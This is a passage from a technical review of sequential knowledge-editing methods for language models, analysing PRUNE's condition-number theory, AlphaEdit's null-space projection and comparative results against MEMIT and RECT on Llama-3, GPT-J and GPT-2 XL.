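PRUNE improved every score in the table, often by a wide margin, but efficacy still fell by more than half between 20 and 200 edits. With or without PRUNE, a model that had learned a concept's new definition usually still treated the old examples as belonging to that concept.

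Two of the task scores overstate how much ability survived. The entailment test has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half right, and from 50 edits onwards the model with PRUNE scored no better than that. A score near zero means the model no longer gives either answer, so PRUNE may have preserved little more on this test than the ability to reply in the right form. On the word problems, the prompt gives a hint and then asks for the final number. This probably explains how a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90%, and it makes the score a weak measure of reasoning.

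### One application or several

PRUNE can also be applied repeatedly during a run. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches using ROME to edit GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, but did not state how often they applied PRUNE in the repeated version.

| Edits | PRUNE applied | Question answering | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once | 22.6 | 99 | 92 | 74.1 |
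| 100 | Several times | 23.0 | 100 | 98 | 76.1 |
| 500 | Once | 17.9 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 72.3 |
| 500 | Several times | 23.0 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 75.1 |

Applying PRUNE repeatedly instead of only at the end made little difference at 100 edits, but it recovered far more of the edits at 500. One likely reason is that an editor computes each update from the model's current state. If PRUNE is applied only at the end, the editor computes later updates from an already damaged model, and compression cannot correct a badly computed update. Repeated use limits this damage during editing. These efficacy scores use the looser pairwise rule.

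### Does the condition number cause the damage?

Ma and colleagues plot the condition number beside the task scores and observe that a steep rise in the condition number often accompanies a rapid fall in the scores. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) also reports a strong correlation between collapse and explosive growth in the overall size of the edited weights. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), which Gu also worked on, finds a strong correlation between collapse and hyperspherical energy, which measures how evenly a layer's weight vectors spread out in direction. All three quantities depend on the same accumulated change, so correlation cannot establish which of them matters.

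The theorem does not settle the question either, because it gives only an upper bound on the disturbance, and a high bound does not show that a large disturbance occurs. The theorem also gives the condition number a smaller role than the argument requires. Since ‖W‖ equals σ_max, κ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ reduces to ‖ΔW‖ / σ_min. The largest singular value cancels in this way in every term of the full theorem.

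In the two-direction example, raising the larger stretching factor from 10 to 100 would raise the condition number from 5 to 50, but the bound for an update of size 0.5 would still be 33%. Editing likewise raises the condition number by increasing the largest singular value, while the smallest barely changes. The higher condition number therefore does not by itself expose the stored pairs to more harm from the next edit, but larger updates do, and MEMIT's updates clearly grew.

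The simple form of the bound also requires the update to be smaller than the smallest singular value of W, because γ must be positive. Ma and colleagues checked that single updates were much smaller than W, but they measured W by its largest singular value, which is an easier standard to meet. PRUNE acts only when the accumulated change exceeds that largest value, and by then the simple bound no longer covers the accumulated change. The output matrix also has more columns than rows, so many different keys return the same value. The theorem covers only the shortest of these keys, which may not be the one the model uses.

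A more direct measure of the damage is how far the value moves when the key stays the same. That shift is ΔWk, and its length is at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k‖, which does not depend on the condition number of W. PRUNE also lowers this bound because it reduces ‖ΔW‖, so the method could work even if the theory behind it were wrong.

MEMIT's recovery after 100 edits is stronger evidence than the correlation because it came from an intervention. Compressing the largest directions of the accumulated change restored the model, so those directions probably caused most of the harm. But the compression lowers the size of the weights and the shifts in stored values as well as the condition number. To isolate the effect of the condition number, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the accumulated change about the same size, for example by raising the smallest singular values of W. The PRUNE paper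 contains no such test. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* later found that disturbances of equal size cause very different amounts of harm depending on their direction, which a single number for the whole matrix cannot capture.

### No particular fact is safe

PRUNE doesn't use keys from preserved knowledge or earlier edits. It therefore compresses two changes with the same singular values in the same way, even if one is orthogonal to every preserved key and the other alters the layer's outputs for those keys. It also doesn't alter a harmful change whose singular values are below the ceiling. PRUNE acts on an update after the editor has computed it, so the editor's objective still has no term for earlier edits. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods, including PRUNE and RECT, as post-processing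 operators.

The original tests also covered only a few hundred edits and did not include batch editing, which the paper leaves to future work. They compared each editor with and without PRUNE but left out RECT, so they cannot show whether PRUNE or RECT protects a model better. Fang and colleagues made that comparison later in 2024.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to the setting of one fact per update in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. They point out that the PRUNE theory covers individual edits but not how the matrix changes over a sequence. Their theorem puts an upper bound on how fast the weights can grow, and the bound's growth rate is the same whether or not PRUNE or RECT is added to the editor. If the editor ignores earlier edits, that rate is linear in the number of edits.

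This limit is probably too pessimistic for PRUNE, because the proof assumes that PRUNE acts on each new update, while the original rule acts on the accumulated sum. The logarithm limits growth much more strictly when it is applied to the sum. If the largest singular value of the sum grows in proportion to the number of edits, its compressed value grows only with the logarithm of that number.

In practice, Liu and colleagues found only a modest benefit when they added PRUNE to a version of AlphaEdit without a history term, on Llama-3. They tried strength settings ranging from leaving the update unchanged to deleting it. PRUNE delayed the collapse, but its benefit lasted only a few hundred edits, while editors with a history term stayed stable for thousands. Repeated decomposition also made PRUNE slow, taking 28 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 16 hours for either MEMIT or RECT.

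## October 2024: AlphaEdit confines updates to a null space

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues released in October 2024, restricts an update based on which keys it would affect, whereas RECT and PRUNE trim updates without considering the keys. It samples keys that represent the model's existing knowledge, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and lets an edit change the weight matrix only along those directions. A penalty in the editing objective protects earlier edits, though less strongly.

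### The idea in continual learning

The technique comes from continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Adam-NSCL for image classifiers that no longer had access to the data from earlier tasks. It relies on the fact that a layer's outputs on the old data do not change if the weight update gives zero when multiplied by every input the layer received during the old tasks. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, so if every layer's update meets this condition, the network's output on the old data also stays the same.

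Storing every old input would take too much memory, so Adam-NSCL keeps only the average of xxᵀ over all inputs x to a layer. This average is a square matrix whose size does not depend on how much data the network has processed. At each training step, Adam-NSCL computes an update with the standard optimizer Adam and projects it onto the null space of this matrix. After each task, it adds the new inputs to the average and recomputes the projection, so every finished task gets the same protection.

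Wang and colleagues noted that a real layer may have no exact null space, because its inputs use every direction at least slightly. So they kept the directions whose singular values were at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. In an example with a pretrained image classifier and a multiple of 50, these directions accounted for less than 5% of the sum of singular values in every layer.

AlphaEdit adopts the projection and the approximation, but it computes its projection once, before the first edit, and never extends it to cover what later edits write.

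### Building the projection matrix

For each weight matrix W that it will edit, AlphaEdit prepares a projection matrix P in five steps:

1. Run Wikipedia text through the unedited model and collect the keys that enter W, as the columns of K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
3. Decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector u is a direction of length 1, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the preserved keys use that direction.
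4. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a cut-off, which the paper sets at 0.01. Put the remaining ones into a matrix Û as columns.
5. Set P = ÛÛᵀ.

Multiplying an update by P removes the part of each row that lies along the discarded directions. Using K₀K₀ᵀ instead of K₀ gives the same P because the two have the same null space. If uᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying on the right by u gives ‖uᵀK₀‖² = 0, so u is orthogonal to every preserved key. K₀K₀ᵀ is also much smaller than K₀ when there are many preserved keys. A key in Llama-3 8B has 14,336 entries, so K₀K₀ᵀ is a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix however many keys go into it.

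Fang and colleagues describe K₀ as having 100,000 columns, one for each sampled fact. The usual procedure produces far more columns, because each text sample contains many tokens and every token has a key. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report about 44 million keys per layer for MEMIT, whose settings AlphaEdit largely follows. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports about 40 million keys from 100,000 sentences.

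P depends only on the unedited model, so it can be computed once and reused for any later set of edits. The preparation is slow, taking 10.8 hours on one GPU in an experiment in *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). After that, the projection adds almost no time to editing. In a timing test by Fang and colleagues, 100 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 seconds with MEMIT.

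### The objective and its solution

AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that solves

minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

and then adds ΔP to W. The three terms have different jobs:

- ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² is the error on the new facts, as in MEMIT.
- ‖ΔP‖² is a regularizer, which keeps the update small.
- ‖ΔPKₚ‖² is the history term, with the keys of all earlier edits as the columns of Kₚ.

MEMIT's term for preserved knowledge is absent. With an exact null space PK₀ = 0, so that term would be zero for every Δ.

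The history term starts as ‖(W + ΔP)Kₚ − Vₚ‖², the error on the earlier edits. Fang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that WKₚ = Vₚ, that is, that the current matrix already returns the intended value for each earlier edit. This is only approximately true, because the objective trades the accuracy of each edit against the other terms. In effect, the history term holds each earlier edit at its current output and does not repair an edit that fell short of its target or has drifted since. With this simplification, the history takes little storage, because the solution needs only KₚKₚᵀ, and the editor can add K₁K₁ᵀ to this matrix after each batch.

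To solve the problem, let R = V₁ − WK₁, as before, and set the derivative to zero. Because P is symmetric and P² = P, this gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Collecting the terms that contain ΔP gives ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP, and so

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The identity matrix I comes from the regularizer and guarantees that the inverse exists. The proof in the paper's appendix has a small gap, because it treats products such as K₁K₁ᵀP as symmetric, which they generally are not. The conclusion still holds, because the sum KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)P. None of these eigenvalues is negative, so adding I makes them all at least 1.

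### How the solution differs from MEMIT's

With a history term, MEMIT's update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Both formulas treat earlier edits in the same way. AlphaEdit inserts P and replaces λK₀K₀ᵀ with I. Fang and colleagues present the change as a single added line of code for the projection, but the replacement also matters because it changes the penalty on moving the weights along the directions that P allows.

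The table shows the penalty each method applies to a change of fixed size along one direction. It assumes that K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over keys, as in MEMIT, and uses λ = 15,000, the setting for Llama-3.

| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT's penalty | AlphaEdit's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | change not allowed |
| 0.02 | 300 | change not allowed |
| 0.005 | 75 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 1 |
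| 0.00001 | 0.15 | 1 |

AlphaEdit restricts updates more than MEMIT does along the directions that preserved keys use most, but much less just below the cut-off. The looser restriction there gives it more room to write new facts, which may partly explain its higher efficacy in the comparison by Fang's group. It also means AlphaEdit does not protect preserved knowledge better than MEMIT in every direction.

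### AlphaEdit on the three-key example

In the toy case, the preserved key is (1, 0, 0), the earlier edit's key is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the new edit's key is (0.6, 0.8, 0). P therefore sets the first entry of an update to zero.

Projecting the original update (0.6r, 0.8r, 0) would leave (0, 0.8r, 0), which changes the new edit's output by only 0.64r. Solving for the update inside the null space instead gives (0, 1.25r, 0), the smallest update there that achieves the full change. This doesn't change the preserved output, but it shifts the earlier edit's output by 0.6 × 1.25r = 0.75r, compared with 0.48r without projection. The shift is larger because the first entry must be zero, so the whole change has to come from the second entry, which the earlier edit also uses.

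An update leaves both outputs unchanged if it is orthogonal to both keys. The only such direction is (0, 0.8, −0.6), and the update along it that completes the new edit is (0, 1.25r, −0.94r). The next table compares these updates with two solutions of AlphaEdit's full objective, each with a different regularizer weight.

| Update | Change in new edit's output (target r) | Shift in preserved output | Shift in earlier edit's output | Norm of update |
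|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | r | 0.6r | 0.48r | r |
| Preserved key protected exactly | r | 0 | 0.75r | 1.25r |
| Both keys protected exactly | r | 0 | 0 | 1.56r |
| AlphaEdit, regularizer weight 1 | 0.34r | 0 | 0.16r | 0.45r |
| AlphaEdit, regularizer weight 0.01 | 0.98r | 0 | 0.01r | 1.52r |

The preserved output is unchanged in both AlphaEdit rows because the projection prevents any change to it. The earlier edit's output still moves in both rows because the history term only penalizes that movement, and the objective balances this penalty against writing the new fact and keeping the update small. When the weight on update size is 0.01, the earlier edit is almost fully protected, but when the weight is 1, its output shifts by nearly half as much as the new edit's. The paper's formula uses a weight of 1, but real keys are not of length 1, so these rows do not show how strong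 the update-size penalty is in a real model.

Fang and colleagues write that their solution leaves both the preserved knowledge and the earlier edits unaffected. Their algebra supports this for preserved knowledge if the null space is exact. For earlier edits, it supports only the claim that the history term reduces the disturbance. Experiments suggest that the term matters in practice, and *BetaEdit* offers an explanation of why it also helps general abilities.

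In general, the smallest update that changes the output for a key k by r, using only the permitted directions, has norm r / ‖Pk‖, where ‖Pk‖ is the length of the key after projection. In the toy case, this length is 1 without protection, 0.8 with one protected key and 0.64 with two, which gives the norms in the table. Each additional protected direction can only shorten the projected key, so exact protection requires larger updates as the list of protected keys grows. If the projected key is zero, the editor cannot write the fact.

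Protecting earlier edits exactly would use up one direction for each edit with an independent key. In Llama-3, 2,000 such edits would use up 14% of the 14,336 directions, and 10,000 would use up 70%. For a new key in a random direction, the smallest update would be about 1.1 times as large as without protection after 2,000 edits, and about 1.8 times as large after 10,000. Real keys overlap more than random ones, so the actual increase would probably be larger.

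Extending the projection to earlier edits would also require decomposing a large matrix again whenever new edits were added. Liu and colleagues later did this in *BetaEdit*, but only once every 1,000 edits to limit the computation.

### What the proof guarantees

For an exact null space, the central result takes one line. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

This holds for an update of any size and for the sum of any number of updates. Any key that is a weighted sum of sampled keys also keeps its output, even if it was not in the sample.

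The guarantee does not cover keys with a component that no sampled key shares. It applies only to the outputs of individual matrices, so it does not cover general abilities. It also assumes that the preserved keys stay the same during editing. AlphaEdit edits five consecutive layers of Llama-3, and the keys in later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones. An exact null space keeps the preserved keys unchanged, by the same layer-by-layer argument as in Adam-NSCL, but with an approximate one, a small change in one layer's output slightly alters the keys that reach the next.

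Sample size seems to matter. When Fang and colleagues cut the data behind K₀ to a tenth, AlphaEdit's specificity on CounterFact with Llama-3 fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, while efficacy fell only from 98.9% to 95.2%. They conclude that protecting neighbouring facts requires a large sample. But if the full sample contained some 40 million keys, a tenth of it would still contain 4 million, and averages over samples that large should be nearly identical. The paper does not explain why the results differ so much.

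Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT is much less sensitive to the number of keys. On GPT-J, about 32,000 keys, less than 0.1% of the usual number, gave nearly the same scores as the full set. They tested only single edits and single batches, so the result may not hold for a long sequence of edits.

The assumption of an exact null space is a more serious problem. K₀K₀ᵀ has a nonzero vector in its null space only if the preserved keys leave some direction completely unused. Gupta and colleagues note that for keys of length 14,336, that many independent keys would rule this out, and the sample contains thousands of times as many keys. Liu and colleagues state that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, which means its exact null space contains only the zero vector.

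If the preserved keys use every direction at least slightly, P would be zero without the cut-off, and AlphaEdit could not make any edits. With the cut-off, AlphaEdit can edit such a model, but every successful edit changes the outputs for at least some preserved keys, so the guarantee that these outputs stay the same is not exact.

### The cut-off is a choice

*EvoEdit* (2025), which updates the null space as editing proceeds, gives the same reason for a cut-off: singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice. To see what the choice of cut-off does, suppose the toy case has a second preserved key, (1, 0.1, 0), very close to the first. The average of kkᵀ over the two keys has eigenvalues of about 1.0025, 0.0025 and 0.

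With a cut-off of 0.01, AlphaEdit treats the direction with eigenvalue 0.0025 as unused. The smallest update that completes the new edit is then about (−0.07r, 1.30r, 0), which shifts the two preserved outputs by about 0.065r in opposite directions. With a cut-off of 0.001, P protects that direction too and allows changes only in the third coordinate. The edit is then impossible because the new key, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is zero in that coordinate.

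The cut-off also weakens the exact guarantee. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over keys, the mean squared change in the preserved outputs is at most the cut-off times the squared norm of the update. With a cut-off of 0.01, the typical change is at most a tenth of the update's norm. This bound is useful for a single small edit but loosens as changes to the weights accumulate. *FedAlphaEdit* points out that the projection would be approximate even without the cut-off, because it is computed from a finite sample of keys. *BetaEdit* measured how much AlphaEdit changes the preserved outputs over a long run.

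Papers disagree on AlphaEdit's settings. The AlphaEdit paper gives a cut-off of 0.01, but Liu and colleagues attribute a value of 0.02 to it. They also set the regularizer's weight to 10, citing AlphaEdit, but the formula in the AlphaEdit paper implies 1, which *FisherEdit* treats as the published value. These differences may reflect settings in the released code. They matter when comparing results because two editors labelled AlphaEdit may behave differently.

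The effect of an absolute cut-off also depends on how the matrix is scaled. The AlphaEdit paper writes K₀K₀ᵀ as a sum over keys. If an implementation used that sum over 44 million keys instead of the average, every eigenvalue would be 44 million times as large, and the same cut-off would protect far more directions. Adam-NSCL's rule avoids this problem because it compares each singular value with the smallest one.

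There is also no obvious place for the cut in the keys' singular values. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* examined layer 8 of Llama-3 and GPT-J and found that the singular values of K₀ fell steeply and then continued in a long tail, with the largest 1% making up over 23% of their sum. The paper argues that the leading directions hold most of the factual knowledge. But usage fades gradually along the tail, so any line between used and unused directions is partly arbitrary.

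### Tests with the projection switched off

Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen of Llama-3's 14,336 directions exceeded the default cut-off, so more than 99% remained available for editing. P was therefore close to the identity matrix, which would leave an update unchanged. They saw the same pattern in the other layers and models they edited.

A projection that removes few directions could still matter, because preserved keys use those directions most heavily. To test this, Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, with and without P, keeping the history term and the regularizer in both versions. At most regularizer weights, the two versions had nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity. Lowering the cut-off so that P removed more directions raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, as the toy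 case would suggest.

The regularizer had a much larger effect. At a weight of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run and the edits failed, even with the projection in place. At weights of 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes mainly from regularization. The exact weight made little difference between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores on Llama-3 stayed between 87.7% and 88.5%.

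Two other results in *FisherEdit* suggest that the projection contributes something. One experiment tests the equivalent of AlphaEdit without P, penalizing all weight changes equally with a penalty weight of 0.001. Specificity was 72.2%, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same penalty weight, while efficacy was 99.9% for both. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because specificity varied by only about 0.3 points when the main AlphaEdit run was repeated with three random orderings of the edits.

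The projection's benefit in these tests was small and appeared in specificity, the metric that should improve when preserved knowledge is protected. The tests with P switched off did not measure general abilities, and 1,000 edits may be too few for small differences in protection to add up.

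## The first direct comparison, at 2,000 to 3,000 edits

The AlphaEdit paper was the first to compare RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit directly. Fang and colleagues used each method to write 2,000 random facts into Llama-3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, in batches of 100, with one set of facts from CounterFact and another from ZsRE. AlphaEdit scored best on nearly every measure, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the model and probably also on how the researchers ran the other methods. Ananth K S later repeated the experiments independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026).

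### Results after 2,000 edits

The table gives efficacy, then specificity, in per cent. The CounterFact scores use the pairwise rule, under which a ruined model scores about 50% on both measures.

| Facts and method | Llama-3 | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, unedited | 7.85 / 89.48 | 16.22 / 83.11 | 22.23 / 78.53 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 65.65 / 51.56 | 98.55 / 63.64 | 94.70 / 60.50 |
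| CounterFact, PRUNE | 68.25 / 49.82 | 86.15 / 53.87 | 82.05 / 53.02 |
| CounterFact, RECT | 66.05 / 61.41 | 98.80 / 72.22 | 92.15 / 65.13 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 98.90 / 67.88 | 99.75 / 75.48 | 99.50 / 66.39 |
| ZsRE, unedited | 36.99 / 31.89 | 26.32 / 27.42 | 22.19 / 24.15 |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 34.62 / 18.49 | 94.91 / 30.39 | 79.17 / 26.42 |
| ZsRE, PRUNE | 24.77 / 20.69 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 21.62 / 13.19 |
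| ZsRE, RECT | 86.05 / 31.67 | 96.38 / 27.79 | 81.02 / 24.85 |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.47 / 32.55 | 99.79 / 28.29 | 94.81 / 25.88 |

AlphaEdit's advantage was largest on Llama-3, which recalled 98.90% of the CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit and less than 70% with each of the other three methods. GPT-J already recalled 98.55% with plain MEMIT, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve efficacy, but its specificity was about 12 points higher.

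MEMIT and PRUNE seem to have largely broken Llama-3. With either method, the edited model had a CounterFact specificity of about 50% and answered fewer of the edited ZsRE questions correctly than the unedited model did. Fluency on CounterFact fell from 635 to 437 with MEMIT and 418 with PRUNE, but only to 622 with AlphaEdit.

RECT was often a strong second. On Llama-3 it recalled 86.05% of the ZsRE edits, compared with 34.62% for MEMIT. On GPT-J it slightly exceeded MEMIT's efficacy on both datasets and had clearly better specificity on CounterFact, but it recalled only 86.58% of the CounterFact edits from paraphrases, against 95.50% for MEMIT. These results extend the evidence for RECT well beyond the twenty facts in its original test, but they cover only twenty updates, so they do not show how it performs over a longer sequence.

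PRUNE did worse than plain MEMIT in five of the six efficacy comparisons. The exception was CounterFact on Llama-3, where PRUNE led by 2.6 points, but both edited models were so badly damaged that the difference means little. The oddest result is on GPT-J with ZsRE facts, where MEMIT recalled 94.91% of its edits and PRUNE 0.15%. PRUNE's specificity there was zero, so the model could no longer answer unrelated questions either. A single compression after the last edit is unlikely to cause this, because it moves the weights back towards those of the original model. A fault in the implementation, or a harmful interaction between repeated compression and later updates, seems more likely.

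AlphaEdit also changed many facts it should have left alone. Llama-3 ranked the true answer above the false one for 89.48% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects before editing, and for 67.88% after AlphaEdit's 2,000 edits. This measure, called specificity, fell by 12 points on GPT-2 XL and 8 on GPT-J. The limited sample of keys and the approximate null space, both discussed above, make such damage possible.

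The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 36.7%. The abstract calls this the improvement AlphaEdit brings to existing methods, while the introduction calls it AlphaEdit's lead over the best of them. In the detailed results, the average lead over the best baseline is only 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% in generalization. The leads reported for Llama-3, 32.85% and 30.60%, exactly match the percentage-point differences between AlphaEdit and RECT on CounterFact. RECT was not the best baseline there, since plain fine-tuning reached 83.33% efficacy. But fine-tuning also reduced fluency to 234, so RECT is arguably the more useful comparison.

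Fang and colleagues also tested MEMIT, RECT and AlphaEdit on two other models, Gemma and phi-1.5, where AlphaEdit's lead was smaller. On CounterFact paraphrases, Gemma recalled 67.83% of the edits with AlphaEdit, 60.36% with MEMIT and 57.48% with RECT. Phi-1.5 recalled 65.12% with AlphaEdit, 56.58% with MEMIT and 58.92% with RECT. AlphaEdit's scores are therefore not near-perfect on every model.

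A sample of GPT-2 XL's text shows problems that the fluency score does not measure. One edit placed Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. When asked how to get there, the model edited with MEMIT produced fragments about seas, and the model edited with RECT repeated "Romania". The model edited with AlphaEdit wrote readable travel advice but named the Italian city of Bari as Romania's capital.

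### General abilities and hidden states

To test general abilities, Fang and colleagues tracked Llama-3 on six tasks as the number of edited facts rose to 3,000. Three tasks involved judging sentiment, grammar and whether two sentences are paraphrases, two tested inference between sentences, and the sixth was the MMLU exam. With AlphaEdit, the model kept its original scores on all six throughout. With the other editors, scores were falling rapidly towards zero after 2,000 facts. Halving the batch size, which doubles the number of updates, gave the same pattern.

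This is AlphaEdit's most important result, because it is the only one in the comparison that measures skills beyond recalling facts. It also shows that a model can recall its edits well and still lose its general abilities. Llama-3 edited with RECT recalled 86.05% of the ZsRE edits, yet the paper reports that its general abilities collapsed, as they did with the other baselines. The paper does not specify which dataset's edits were used in the ability test. If they came from CounterFact, on which RECT did much worse, the contrast may be less sharp.

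Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. They expected overfitting to shift the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. To check, they recorded hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, then reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. AlphaEdit's points stayed close to the original distribution on all three models. The other methods' points moved visibly, and on Llama-3 the distribution's trend appeared to reverse after RECT.

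The plots are weaker evidence than the task scores. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort large distances and the overall layout, so an apparent reversal in a plot may not directly reflect a change in the model. An appendix measures the shifts with several statistics, such as the overlap between the distributions before and after editing. These statistics agree with the plots, but they also seem to be calculated from the t-SNE output. Measuring distances between the full hidden states would have been a more direct test.

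### Adding the projection to RECT and PRUNE

RECT and PRUNE act on a finished update, so they can be combined with AlphaEdit's projection. When Fang and colleagues added the projection code to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, editing performance rose by 28.24% on average and general abilities by 42.65%. These figures are probably percentage points, because a relative gain over task scores near zero would be much larger.

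The combined methods also did well on particular kinds of fact. Fang and colleagues divided CounterFact by subject, such as languages, and tested groups of at least 300 facts. Even in the harder groups, the methods with projection averaged more than 90% across efficacy and generalization.

In principle, PRUNE is more compatible with the projection than RECT is. If every update lies in the null space, so does their sum. Shrinking the sum's singular values keeps its input directions, so PRUNE leaves the protection intact. RECT can break the protection by setting entries to zero. Suppose a preserved key is (1, 1, 0) and the projected update is (1, −1, 0). Their product is zero, so the preserved output does not change. If RECT keeps only the first entry, the update becomes (1, 0, 0) and shifts the preserved output by 1. Projecting again gives (0.5, −0.5, 0), which restores the protection but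 also changes an entry that RECT had set to zero. The paper does not give the order of these steps in its combined version.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the projection. When Yang and colleagues removed it but kept the history term and regularizer, the results changed little, so adding the projection alone should help only a little. The larger gain in the AlphaEdit paper may have come partly from other differences, or the projection may matter more in longer runs and in methods without those terms. Testing each baseline with the regularizer and history term but no projection would have separated these possibilities.

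### Were the baselines at a disadvantage?

Fang and colleagues do not say which editor they applied RECT and PRUNE to. It was presumably MEMIT, since ROME cannot write a batch of 100 facts in one update.

PRUNE's scores are the least certain. Its code was not public, so Fang and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's description. They set what they call the threshold for retaining eigenvalues to e, or about 2.72. In the original method, the threshold is the largest singular value of the unedited matrix, and e is one possible base for the logarithm. If Fang and colleagues used e as the threshold, they tested a different method. Ma and colleagues also tuned the base for each editor, model and dataset, whereas the comparison seems to have used one setting throughout.

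The batches may also have put PRUNE at a disadvantage. It was originally tested on facts written one at a time, and it compresses the summed updates on the premise that their excess size is redundant. When those updates carry 2,000 different facts, more of the size may come from facts the model needs to keep, so the compression could remove useful information too.

The history term may matter even more. The AlphaEdit paper includes it in MEMIT's sequential formula but does not make clear whether all the MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE runs used it. If none of them did, AlphaEdit was the only method in the experiment that protected earlier edits.

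In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested recall more fairly by adding the history term to every method that lacked it. They used the same schedule of 2,000 facts in batches of 100, on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. MEMIT and RECT reached 99.6% efficacy on a version of CounterFact under the pairwise rule, and PRUNE and AlphaEdit reached 99.4%. In the earlier comparison, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE had scored between 65.65% and 68.25%.

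Under a stricter rule that required an exact match with the new answer, AlphaEdit had the lowest recall of the four methods. It scored 95.6%, compared with 98.2% for MEMIT, 97.8% for PRUNE and 98.4% for RECT. AlphaEdit also had the lowest recall on the other model in the study, Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 86.0% and the others scored between 93.3% and 93.5%.

These results suggest that AlphaEdit's large lead in recall on Llama-3 came mainly from the history term rather than the projection. They are not conclusive, because the study did not run the same code without the history term, and its version of Llama-3 probably differed from the one in the AlphaEdit paper. The study also did not measure specificity or general abilities, so MEMIT with a history term may recall its edits as well as AlphaEdit does but do more damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

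### Negation and fact-checking

All these methods also share a problem that high recall can hide. Liu and colleagues argue that an edit may create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer without changing what the model treats as true. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but give some other answer after "is not".

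The researchers tested both prompts after editing. They also asked the model whether statements containing the new facts were true or false. The table gives their results for Llama-3, in per cent, first for CounterFact and then for ZsRE. The first two columns use exact matches.

| Method | New answer after the normal prompt | New answer after the negated prompt | Model judges the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
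| MEMIT | 98.2 / 95.5 | 69.4 / 87.0 | 64.6 / 64.4 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 / 95.2 | 69.4 / 85.8 | 63.8 / 64.7 |
| RECT | 98.4 / 95.1 | 69.2 / 86.0 | 64.2 / 63.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 / 94.2 | 73.1 / 87.5 | 76.5 / 70.9 |

With all four methods, the model usually gave the new answer even after "is not". When the researchers instead edited with the negated sentence and then gave the normal prompt, the four models still gave the answer the edit had ruled out in 81% to 83% of CounterFact cases.

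Such errors are likely with these editors because the model processes text from left to right. The key for "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so the edited matrix returns the same value in both cases, and only later layers can account for the negation. RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit all keep this design because they change how an update affects other keys but not what the key represents.

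However, the evidence does not support the paper's claim that all the methods collapsed completely on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false facts, Llama-3 gave the new answer after a negated prompt in only 4.2% of cases with AlphaEdit and 5.0% to 6.2% with the other three. Evidently, the later layers can sometimes handle negation even when the value at the subject is the same. The paper also gives no results for unedited models on negated versions of facts they already know. Language models often handle negation poorly, so that control would show how much of the problem comes from editing.

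AlphaEdit did best of the four methods on the true-or-false test with Llama-3, even though its direct recall was the lowest. This might mean its edits connect better with the rest of the model's knowledge. But on Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit came last on CounterFact, with 31.2% compared with MEMIT's 37.3%. The test also counts only how often the model accepts edited statements, leaving out cases where the model accepted the statement before editing or gave no clear answer. It has no matching set of false statements, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would score well.

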